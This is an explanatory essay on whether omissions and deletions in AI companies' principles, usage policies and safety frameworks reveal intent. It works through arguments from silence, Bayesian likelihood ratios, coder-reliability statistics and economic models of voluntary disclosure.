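# What AI company principles leave out, and what that shows about intent

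## What AI companies publish and how something can be missing from it

Companies that develop AI models publish statements of principle, rules for customers, and plans for handling severe risks. Journalists, campaigners and researchers read these documents partly for what they leave out, and often treat an omission as a sign of what the company intends. In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer, while outside experts told The Intercept that the company appeared to be weakening its stance against military business. The conclusions a reader can draw from such an omission depend first on the kind of document, because its purpose determines what a reader could expect to find in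 it.

### The documents

Principles and charters are the broadest documents AI companies publish. Executives write or sign them to tell the public what the company aims to do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter does contain one quite specific promise. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work), OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Our principles*, by the company's chief executive (Altman, 2026), leaves out that promise and lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Neither text names a penalty for departing from it, or an outside body that could impose one. Altman does promise to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, and outsiders can at least check whether he keeps that promise.

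A mission statement in a tax filing looks similar but has a different reader, the Internal Revenue Service. Most US charities file an annual return to show that they still qualify for tax exemption. The returns are public, so nonprofits also use them to signal their missions, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out. The form asks for a brief description. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The *Return* for 2024 gives it as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". An accounting firm prepared the later return and Altman signed it under penalty of perjury, so it carries legal weight that a blog post doesn't. But the legal requirement is that the return be accurate, and a one-line mission can leave out the word "safely" and still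 be accurate.

Usage policies are rules that a company writes for its customers and enforces itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, and a suspected violator may face a warning, throttled access or termination. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of a contract with each individual user. Anthropic has most of the power in that contract, because it may revise the terms at its discretion, and a user who rejects the revision has to stop using the service. Deleting a ban from such a policy lifts a restriction on customers but does not commit the company to anything. A ban that stays in the policy may still not apply to every customer. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners.

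Safety frameworks set out how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. They specify which capabilities count as dangerous, how staff will test for them, and what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve developers have published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies committed to doing so. Regulators, auditors and the public read these frameworks, and outsiders have some power to enforce them. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects and to comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's Attorney General enforces the civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety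 Frameworks*, put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

Companies also write specifications for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These are written for the people who train the model and, through training, for the model itself. Enforcement depends largely on whether the training worked. In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI lists such specifications as one of several safeguards, along with contract terms and oversight of customers.

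A reader looking for a company's limits on military use has no reason to expect them in a framework written to satisfy California's statute, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The reader does have reason to expect them in a usage policy, though the details may be in a linked document. For example, the OpenAI policy in force since November 2026 bars national security uses that the company has not reviewed and approved, but the partnership principles give a fuller account of what the company will refuse and what "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force requires.

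### Kinds of omission

An omission is the absence of something that a stated baseline leads readers to expect. The simplest kind is a subject that a company never mentions. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

Readers can detect a deletion only by comparing two versions of a document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through successive safety frameworks. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its framework to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards, but omitted that promise from version 3.0. Weakening keeps a commitment but makes it less binding. Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make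 the model misbehave), and later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Relocation moves a commitment elsewhere, as when Anthropic removed its plans for auditing its security from the main framework and put a shorter version in a separate compliance document.

Companies withhold some existing text from the public. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) does quote selected language. California's statute lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, so readers at least know that something was removed.

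These kinds can be hard to tell apart, and anyone who compares only two passages will count too many deletions. Zhu first recorded OpenAI's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" as removed, then changed the entry to "weakened" because the new version kept a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Zhu also changed the entry for Anthropic's audit plans from "removed" to "relocated" after checking the compliance document. In OpenAI's tax return for 2024, the mission line lacks "safely", but the description of the year's work, a page later, still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity".

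### Three baselines

Studies of these documents identify what is missing by comparing each one with what other companies publish, a checklist written by outsiders, or the company's own earlier version. Whether the same text passes can depend on which comparison is used.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, but still fell about two-thirds short of a full score. It looks more complete than the median company's framework, which scored 18%, but thin next to the "peer ceiling" of 54%. That is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each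 criterion.

The ranking changes again when each text is compared with its earlier versions. Cohere, a smaller developer, came last on the checklist with 8%, but its text counts as complete by this standard because Zhu's corpus contains only one labelled version of its framework and so records no deletions. Anthropic has published nine versions and has dropped commitments between them. Comparison over time therefore counts against companies that promised a great deal early on, and it cannot detect the absence of commitments that nobody ever made.

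Checklists also differ from one another. California's ten subjects include thresholds for dangerous capabilities but not an explicit statement of how much risk the company will accept. Stelling and colleagues ask for that statement, and every company scored below 25% on it. A framework could therefore satisfy the statute on this point and still fail the researchers' test. They call their criteria aspirational and concede that a company may do more internally than it writes down, so a low score shows that a commitment is missing, but not necessarily that the company doesn't follow the practice.

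### What "intent" can mean

Someone who infers intent from an omission may think the company plans to do what its text no longer rules out. If so, the conduct should follow fairly soon, and preparations such as negotiations or product work should already be under way when the text changes. Several years with neither would count against the inference.

Or the reader may mean only that the company wants to keep an option open. This claim predicts much less, since the conduct may or may not follow, depending on what customers ask for and what rivals do. The signs are discretionary wording, case-by-case approval, and reluctance to restore the ban when critics ask for it. The claim is hard to refute because it fits the evidence whether or not the company uses the option.

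A claim of concealment is about what a company discloses more than what it does. If the claim is true, we would expect the company's own account of a revision to omit the change, unwelcome changes to be harder to find than welcome ones, and spokespeople to avoid direct questions. The company may already be engaging in the conduct it is concealing.

When version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development unilaterally, the company published a long explanation, as Zhu records. This is strong evidence that it was not concealing the change, but it does not show whether the company had a plan or wanted an option. An omission may also have none of these three explanations, since an editor may cut for length, or a lawyer may think that another clause already covers the point. How strongly a silence favours one explanation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable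 the silence is if that explanation is true than if it is false.

It can also be unclear whose intent an omission reflects. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), an outside expert, David Kris, helped run the process that produced the partnership principles, the company held listening sessions, and employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships took part. In a process like that, one person may cut a sentence because it repeats another, and an executive may approve the cut because it makes a deal easier, without either knowing the other's reason. The intentions that matter for predicting conduct are those of whoever decides on contracts and releases, and that person may not have drafted any of the text. Partly for similar reasons, Zhu declines to infer intent from unannounced changes, suggesting that the people who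 write change lists may simply be promoting the new measures.

### How researchers count what is missing

Many of the figures on omissions come from content analysis, in which coders read each document against a codebook, a set of written rules that lets others repeat the work. The codebook must first define the unit to be counted. Zhu counts commitments, which are statements in which the company binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Splitting one commitment into three can triple the number of changes, so percentages from studies with different units are not directly comparable.

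Zhu's codebook also has rules for when dropping an item from a list is a material change. It is material if the list begins with "including", because that list defines the scope of a commitment, but not if the list begins with "for example", which only illustrates. OpenAI's old policy had "military and warfare" in an "including" list, so its removal would count as material under the same rule.

If the rules are clear, coders working separately should reach the same codes. The simple percentage of matching codes flatters them whenever one code is very common, and in studies of omission "absent" often is. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

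κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark 90 out of 100 documents as silent on a topic, and their codes match on 90 documents. They would match on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is mediocre despite the 90% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with more than two coders and with missing codes. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff treats 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The correction for chance can matter a lot. In one of Zhu's checks, on 249 disputed entries, two rounds of coding matched 93% of the time on whether a change was material,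 but alpha was only 0.43 because nearly all the entries were material.

A high value shows that coders applied the rules in the same way, but it is not evidence that the rules pick out what matters, since people can apply a poor rule in perfect agreement. To make their scores reliable, Stelling and colleagues instead had several researchers review every score until few disagreements remained. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers could dispute individual scores.

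## When silence counts as evidence

A reliable count can show that a passage is missing, but the reader still has to decide whether its absence is evidence of anything. Historians often have to make a similar judgment about whether something happened when no surviving document mentions it. They call an inference from such an absence an argument from silence.

### The historians' conditions

Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out the classic conditions for treating silence as evidence in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). They traced the argument to the everyday thought, "If it were true, we should have heard of it." This is sound only if somebody observed and recorded every fact of the kind in question and all the records survive, which is rare. They therefore accepted the argument in only two situations. The first is when a writer set out to list every fact of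 a certain class and knew all of them. The *Notitia dignitatum*, for example, is a Roman register that covered all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. The second is when the fact is too striking for the writer to have left out. Gregory of Tours could not have described the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, if there had been any. Langlois and Seignobos also warned that authorities often keep well-known facts out of the record, so a lack of recorded complaints from peasants does not show that nobody was suffering.

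*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) reports that John Lange, in a 1966 article in *History and Theory*, reduced the conditions to three. The document must survive, its author must have meant to list all events of the relevant class, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Lange thought the argument was only suggestive even when all three were met. He wanted a historian and "some probability logician" to work out together how strong such arguments are.

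A company document's silence on a matter counts as evidence only if the author knew of the matter and had reason to mention it there, and the reader has the full text. A company knows whether it is negotiating with an army, though the employee who drafts the usage policy may not. Most arguments from silence fail because the author had no clear reason to mention the matter. A register of provinces is meant to be complete, but a charter with five broad principles is not written to list everything the company will refuse to do. A framework written to cover the ten subjects in California's statute is closer to such a register, at least on those subjects. A reader who has the main policy but not the pages it links to, or the contracts that override it, has only part of the record.

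Historians typically infer from silence about an event that it did not happen, but critics of AI companies often go further and infer a positive fact from a missing denial. For example, a critic may see that a company has not ruled out military sales and conclude that it plans them. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the example of a picnic organiser who reports only that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". The remark is uninformative if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, it means that Smith is coming. The strength of the inference depends on how complete the record is, which Hahn and colleagues call epistemic closure. A train timetable has high epistemic closure, so passengers can safely assume that the train does not stop at a station missing from the list.

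They also asked 72 undergraduates to rate such inferences, apparently on a scale from 0 to 10. Inferring a positive fact from a missing denial averaged 3.4 across four kinds of record. For a library catalogue, that inference scored 6.2, compared with 4.0 for inferring a missing book from a missing entry. These ratings measure what people find convincing, which may differ from what is correct, but they fit the idea that the kind of record matters. Companies do not consider every possible customer and list the ones they would refuse, so a refusal missing from a usage policy is usually more like an unanswered invitation than a station missing from a timetable.

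### Bayes' rule

Probability theory can supply what Lange asked for. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), applied to an omission, the rule is:

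odds after seeing the omission = odds before × P(omission, if the claim is true) / P(omission, if the claim is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. So the omission of a ban on military use is evidence of military plans only if a company with such plans would be more likely to leave out the ban than a company without them.

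Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this rule to argue against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more probable after a visit than without one. Stephens requires that the person is not already certain of the answer, that the evidence they are looking for really is more probable if the claim is true, and that they take into account everything else they know. For example, someone sharing the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks can learn nothing from clean snow.

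The observer must also have looked, since a person who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Someone who reads only the announcement of a new policy and then reports that the policy contains no ban makes the same mistake. Stephens concedes that the argument shows which way a belief should move, but not how far.

In 2014, the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a way to estimate how strongly a source's silence about an event suggests that it did not happen. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead 2018) explains that the method multiplies three probabilities: that the writer would have noticed the event if it happened, that the writer would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and reached modern historians. Suppose each is 0.9. The product is 0.73, so there was a 27% chance of silence even if the event happened. If someone thought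 beforehand that the event was 50% likely, and assumes that a source would almost never report an event that did not happen, the silence raises the probability that it did not happen to 79%. If each of the three probabilities is 0.67, the result is only 59%. An argument from silence can therefore be weak even when each of its conditions is more likely than not to hold. Stelling and colleagues concede that companies may do more than they write down, which casts doubt on the probability of recording, and that doubt alone can remove most of an argument's force.

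The problem gets worse when an argument from silence depends on a second silence. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's book is lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who does not report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. This argument needs six probabilities, three for each writer. If each is 0.95, a 50% starting probability that Cassels was right rises to 79%, but if each is 0.6, it rises only to about 51%. People reason in the same way when they conclude that a company lacks a safety practice because a news story about its framework does not mention one. They could remove the uncertainty about what the news story left out by reading the framework itself.

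### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company plans to sell to the military, and then reads its usage policy. The table lists three things the reader might find.

| What the reader finds | Probability if the company plans sales | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
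| (a) The policy never mentioned the military, and most peers' policies don't either | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| (b) The company cut an explicit ban and changed little else | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| (c) The ban went in a rewrite that shortened the whole document | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 27% |

For (b), multiplying the odds of 0.25 by 10 gives 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 would plan military sales and 800 would not. Sixty of the 200 and 24 of the 800 would cut the ban, so 60 of the 84 companies that cut it would have a plan. In (a), 190 companies with a plan would have silent policies, but so would 640 without one, so the reader learns very little from the silence.

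The evidence in (b) is far stronger than in (a), even though 30% is much lower than 95%, because only the ratio matters. The 30% is low because a company that wants military customers can leave its ban in place and grant exceptions, or sign a separate contract. For the same reason, keeping a ban is weaker evidence than removing one. On the same numbers, a reader who sees the ban still in place should lower their estimate from 20% to only about 15%.

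Deletion can be stronger evidence than absence because it rules out several ordinary explanations. If a policy never had a military ban, perhaps nobody thought of the subject, or nobody thought it belonged in that document. If the company cut a ban, somebody once thought it belonged there. *Arguments From Silence* (Brooks, 2017) gives an example from the Gospels. Luke never mentions the Atonement, the doctrine that Jesus's death redeemed humanity. On its own, this might mean that Luke had not heard of it. But Luke used Mark's Gospel as a source and left out the two passages that refer to the doctrine. He also knew Paul's letters, in which Paul insists on it, yet he never shows Paul preaching it in Acts. Brooks concludes that Luke did not want the doctrine in the tradition. A modern reader who had only Luke's text would not know that there was anything to leave out.

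When a company rewrites a whole policy, the ordinary explanations for a missing ban become plausible again. If the company halves the policy's length, many clauses go, and a ban may go with them for reasons unrelated to its subject. OpenAI said it rewrote its policy in 2024 for clarity, in effect claiming that the case resembled (c), while its critics treated it more like (b). Readers can compare the military ban with the policy's other prohibitions. If the rewrite removed 8 of 20 other named prohibitions, then 0.40 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the military ban would have gone anyway. If it removed none of the other 20, the case is much closer to (b), even though the company changed the wording throughout.

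The company may have staged the rewrite to bury the deletion. Bayes' rule can account for this, but only with the further assumption that companies with military plans are more likely to rewrite their policies. If they were twice as likely to, the ratio in (c) would double to 3 and the probability would rise from 27% to 43%. That doubling would need some evidence, though, and most companies have ordinary reasons to rewrite their policies from time to time.

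The result in (b) is also fragile. It depends mostly on the 0.03 chance that a company without a plan cuts such a ban, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 0.10, the ratio falls from 10 to 3 and the answer falls from 71% to 43%. The result also depends on the reader's starting estimate. With a ratio of 10, a reader who starts at 5% ends up at about 34%. Two people who agree on what a deletion shows can therefore still disagree about whether the company has a plan.

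### Rival explanations

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes learns that a dog did not bark on the night somebody took a racehorse from its stable, and infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that Holmes never checks the alternatives. The dog might have been asleep, eating, or drugged like the stable boy. The witnesses might have missed the barking or lied about it. Nobody in the story raises these possibilities, because they trust Holmes.

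Someone who reads a plan into an omission can make the same mistake by testing the plan against one alternative, usually the company's own explanation, and treating the failure of that explanation as proof. But evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* places at the centre of Bayesian reasoning, and there are usually several competitors. For company documents, the main ones are these:

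- The list has a limited scope. A framework about catastrophic risks will not cover ordinary policing, for example. If this is the explanation, comparable subjects should be missing as well.
- A lawyer advised against the sentence. Because California can enforce published frameworks, a company has a reason to delete even a promise that it keeps. One would then expect firm wording to become vaguer throughout the document, on harmless subjects as well as sensitive ones.
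- The authors wanted a short text. In that case the new version should be shorter overall, and the cuts should fall on detail of every kind.
- The subject was too new. If so, peers' documents from the same months should also lack it, and the company should add it once the subject becomes familiar.
- Somebody forgot. A company that made a mistake can correct it cheaply once critics point it out, so refusal to restore the text counts against this explanation.
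- Another document covers the point. The reader can check this directly, as Zhu did before recording Anthropic's audit plans as relocated.

Brooks's list of reasons an ancient text might omit something overlaps with this one. It includes the text being too short and the matter being irrelevant to the discussion. Brooks adds that some things are too familiar to need saying. This applies to companies too, since a policy may contain no rule against an obvious crime because another clause already requires customers to obey the law. Other reasons on the list, such as social embarrassment and political danger, are closer to concealment.

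A reader who overlooks some of the rival explanations in (b) will overestimate the chance that a company plans military sales. The 0.03 is an average over all companies without such plans, and they may differ widely. Suppose that 100 of these 800 companies want to keep the option open, and 17 of them cut the ban. The other 700 have no interest in military work, and 7 of them cut it by mistake, for brevity or on legal advice. If the reader considers only these innocent reasons, he compares the 60 companies that cut the ban and plan military sales with just 7 others, and puts the chance of a plan at 90%. Including the 17 brings it back to 71%.

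Comparing two explanations is legitimate. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that the relative odds among a few suspects are correct whatever probability the remaining suspects have. But the odds between two suspects are not the probability that one of them is guilty. In this example, the deletion also does little to distinguish the two explanations that critics care about most, since a company with a plan cuts the ban 30% of the time and a company that wants an option cuts it 17% of the time, a ratio of less than 2.

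### Counting one omission several times

Companies reuse their usage policies in other documents. A consumer contract may incorporate the policy, a help page may summarise it, and a page for developers may copy its list of prohibited uses. When the company cuts a ban from the policy, the ban disappears from the other three as well. A critic can then truthfully report that the ban is missing from four documents, but the four omissions result from a single decision and count as one piece of evidence.

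Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if each new omission would still be informative to someone who already knew about the others. In case (c), the ratio was 1.5. Four such ratios multiply to about 5, which would raise the probability of a plan from 20% to 56%. But if three of the documents simply copy the fourth, their ratios are 1, because copies of a document without the ban would lack it whether or not the company had a plan. The correct answer is then still 27%. Stephens's requirement to use everything one knows means that a reader who knows how the documents are connected has to take that into account, just as the person in the cabin has to remember the friend who covers up tracks.

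Several deletions in one revision may not be independent evidence of intent. If a company drops five commitments on the same day, one decision to shorten the text or make it less binding may explain all five. Five news stories about a deletion also add no evidence if all the reporters compared the same two versions. Independent evidence would have to come from a source that the shared text did not influence, such as a contract template drafted by another department or a submission to a government written before the revision. Even these are only partly independent if the same executive approved them.

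### Choosing the omission afterwards

In case (b), an innocent company has a 3% chance of cutting its military ban. But a long policy may have 100 clauses whose removal would worry somebody. If each has a 3% chance of being removed for innocent reasons, and the chances are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be removed. *Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* applies the same principle to news: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." Stelling and colleagues' study contains 780 scores, each of which could have been a striking zero. A critic who searches enough text and reports the worst gap will nearly always find something to report, even about an innocent company.

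The deletion of a military ban is still evidence about military sales even if a reader found it while looking for anything suspicious. But the reader has usually chosen the hypothesis to fit the omission, and would have suspected a plan involving elections if the missing clause had concerned elections. If there are 100 possible plans, a reader who would assign a 20% starting probability to whichever one matched the missing clause must have expected the company to have about 20 of them. If 1% is a more sensible starting probability, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it only to 9%.

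Hindsight makes omissions hard to judge as evidence, because almost any omission fits some story once a reader knows about it. Zeckhauser, a political economist, describes a similar tendency in historical writing, which he calls explanation bias. People who know how events turned out treat a plausible cause as a probable one. If a company deletes part of its principles and later signs a military contract, the deletion looks like preparation. To judge whether it was, a reader would also need to know how many companies made similar deletions and signed no such contract.

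A reader can also select evidence by looking at only one side. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can, under certain conditions, count against it. But they add that someone who relies on this while ignoring an equal lack of arguments on the other side is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision". A reader who counts a missing ban as evidence should also count the bans the company kept and the restrictions it added. If a thorough search finds no military contracts, job advertisements or products, that silence counts as evidence against a military plan.

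The best protection is to settle the checklist before reading the documents. Analysts write down which subjects they will look for, in which documents, what wording will count as present, and which conclusion each absence would support. They then report every result, including the items they found. This stops them from forming a hypothesis to fit an omission they have already noticed, and it shows readers how many chances there were to find one. "The policy lacks a ban on X" sounds much less alarming as "the policy lacks 3 of the 40 items on the list, and its peers lack 4 on average". For deletions, the company's earlier version can serve as the checklist, since nobody can adjust it afterwards, provided the analyst follows every commitment in it and not just the one that caused the controversy.

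*Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians facing gaps in the record specify what they would expect the missing evidence to show, so that later disclosures can test their interpretation. Someone who thinks a company cut a ban to make way for a contract could likewise write down what the company's emails or contracts from that period should contain, before a court or journalist obtains them.

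A checklist does not help much if its author has already read the documents and included the gaps that stood out. Criteria from outside, such as a statute or the practices of older industries, are safer. A list drawn up in advance also cannot include an omission that nobody foresaw. An analyst who finds one need not ignore it, but should treat it as a new hypothesis and test it on separate evidence, such as the next revision or the conduct of other companies that made the same omission. Duncan similarly describes Holmes's inference about the dog as a well-chosen guess that led Holmes to firmer evidence about the thief.

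## Why an informed source says nothing: models and experiments

The probabilities of silence that go into a likelihood ratio have to come from outside Bayes' rule. Psychologists and economists have tried to derive them from what the silent party knows, what it wants others to believe, and the consequences it would face for lying. They mostly had politicians, colleagues and salesmen in mind, so their results apply only partly to an AI company's documents.

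### Bias, expertise and the pressure to be accurate

A person who says nothing when a partner accuses them of an affair looks guilty. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) trace this impression to a conflict of motives. A faithful partner would simply deny the accusation, while an unfaithful one would also like to deny it but may stay silent out of reluctance to lie.

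In their model, somebody asks a source whether a claim is true, and the answer depends on the source's expertise, bias and accuracy constraints. An expert source knows the truth, while a source without expertise has no belief either way. Bias has a direction, which is what the source would like people to think, and an intensity, which is how far the source puts that wish ahead of honesty. Accuracy constraints are the pressures against saying something false, from conscience to fines and prison. The model predicts these responses:

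| The source | Believes the claim | Believes it is false | Has no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants people to reject the claim, high pressure to be accurate | Says nothing | Denies it | Says nothing |
| Strongly wants people to reject the claim, low pressure | Denies it | Denies it | Denies it |
| Strongly wants people to accept the claim, high pressure | Affirms it | Says nothing | Says nothing |
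| Strongly wants people to accept the claim, low pressure | Affirms it | Affirms it | Affirms it |
| Has no strong bias | Affirms it | Denies it | Says nothing |

A strongly biased source under little pressure says whatever suits it, so its answer reveals nothing about what it believes. Under high pressure, the same source speaks only when the truth is convenient. If it wants to deny a claim but stays silent, it either believes the claim or knows nothing about it. A listener who is sure the source is an expert can rule out ignorance and conclude that the claim is true.

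Real listeners are rarely sure which row of the table applies, so in the model they assign a probability to each row. Young and colleagues simulated many combinations, and silence moved the listener's belief away from whatever the source wanted people to think. The shift was smaller when the source might have known nothing, and larger when the pressure to be accurate was high.

### Two tests of the model

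Young and colleagues then tested whether people reason this way. In the first study, 325 British adults read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question. The politician's government had reformed its taxes, and senior economic officials had just received a private expert report on the results. Three things varied in a 2×2×2 design:

- The politician was either the minister in charge of the government's finances or a very junior member of parliament from outside the finance department.
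- The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street.
- The question was either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would like to affirm, or whether they had worsened its debt, which the politician would like to deny.

After each dialogue, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident a listener should be that the reforms had worked.

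A separate group of 49 people, who had not seen the dialogues, estimated how biased, expert and constrained each politician would be. On average, they rated the minister's expertise at 72 out of 100 and the junior politician's at 45. They rated the pressure on the minister to be accurate at 67 in Parliament and 42 in the street. Young and colleagues ran these estimates through the model, and the beliefs it predicted explained 98.14% of the variance in the main group's average ratings.

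There were only eight averages, though, half from questions the politician wanted to affirm and half from questions the politician wanted to deny. A model that got only the direction of the inference right would probably have explained much of the variance. But the participants also responded to expertise and, less strongly, to the setting, as the model predicts. The study measured how people interpret silence, which may differ from how much a real minister's silence reveals.

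In the other study, participants read that a man called Keith said nothing when somebody asked whether his colleague Carl had committed a misdemeanour, such as embezzling money or faking an illness. Across scenarios, Keith was Carl's close friend or his enemy, worked with him every day or rarely saw him, and faced the question at an official enquiry or a company party. This study had more problems than the first. A programming error ejected some participants at random, which left 939 ratings from 185 people instead of 1,696 from 212. Young and colleagues had also preregistered a different version of the model, with a single variable for bias and no separate step for what the source believes. They concede that the change makes this study weaker evidence for the current version.

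The ratings matched the model's predictions when Keith was a friend. As the model also predicted, an enemy's silence made Carl look less guilty than a friend's silence did. But when Keith was anenemy, participants drew stronger conclusions if he rarely saw Carl and if the question came at a party, the opposite of what the model predicted. Young and colleagues suspect that participants thought loyalty among colleagues might keep even an enemy quiet, but they have not found a version of the model that includes loyalty and reproduces the results.

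An AI company is more like the friend, since it would like to deny an unwelcome claim about itself. Both studies supported that half of the model. Loyalty still matters if the company is protecting a customer who wants a contract kept private.

### Why a seller with good news speaks

In economists' models of voluntary disclosure, unlike in Young and colleagues' model, the source considers how the audience will interpret its silence. These models usually assume that a seller can withhold a fact about a product but cannot lie about it, perhaps because buyers can check it later. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that under these conditions the seller will end up disclosing everything.

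Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by revealing their quality, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3 and pay only 2, so the seller with a 3 speaks up. The price for silent sellers falls to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 speaks up too. Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

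The same reasoning applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box of apples "at least six". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. Readers who applied this reasoning to company policies would take each vague commitment in its weakest sense. They would treat a promise that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" as no promise to update them.

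But the conditions are demanding. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, disclosure must cost nothing, and anyone must be able to verify what is disclosed. Milgrom also assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is holding something back, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." That is realistic when a buyer asks about a particular feature and the seller will not answer, but much less so when the buyer has only a brochure and does not know what facts the seller could have included.

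Milgrom also analyses a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the worst one reported. A policy with room for only twenty prohibitions limits the company in the same way. If the company chose the twenty that readers would like best, the absence of any other prohibition shows only that readers would have liked it no more than the weakest of the twenty, so it could still be a respectable one.

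### When unravelling stops

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives two classic reasons why informed people stay silent even when their news is not terrible. One is the cost of disclosure, which might be the price of an audit or the value of the information to competitors. The economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such a cost can stop the unravelling.

Suppose disclosure costs 1.2 in the example with five qualities. When everyone is silent and the price is 3, only the seller with a 5 gains by disclosing, because 5 − 1.2 is 3.8. The price paid to silent sellers then falls to 2.5, so the seller with a 4 also gains by disclosing, which leaves 2.8. The price falls again to 2, but the seller with a 3 stays silent because disclosing would leave only 1.8. Buyers who see no disclosure know only that the quality is 1, 2 or 3.

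The same cost can also produce a different stable result. If buyers expect only sellers with a 1 or a 2 to be silent, they will pay 1.5 for a silent seller's product. The seller with a 3 then prefers to disclose and keep 1.8, which confirms the buyers' expectation. So what an audience can infer from silence depends partly on who it already expects to be silent.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that competitors could not use, such as earnings forecasts. As Smith explains, Dye answered that the audience may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it, so one who withholds bad news can pass for one who has no news.

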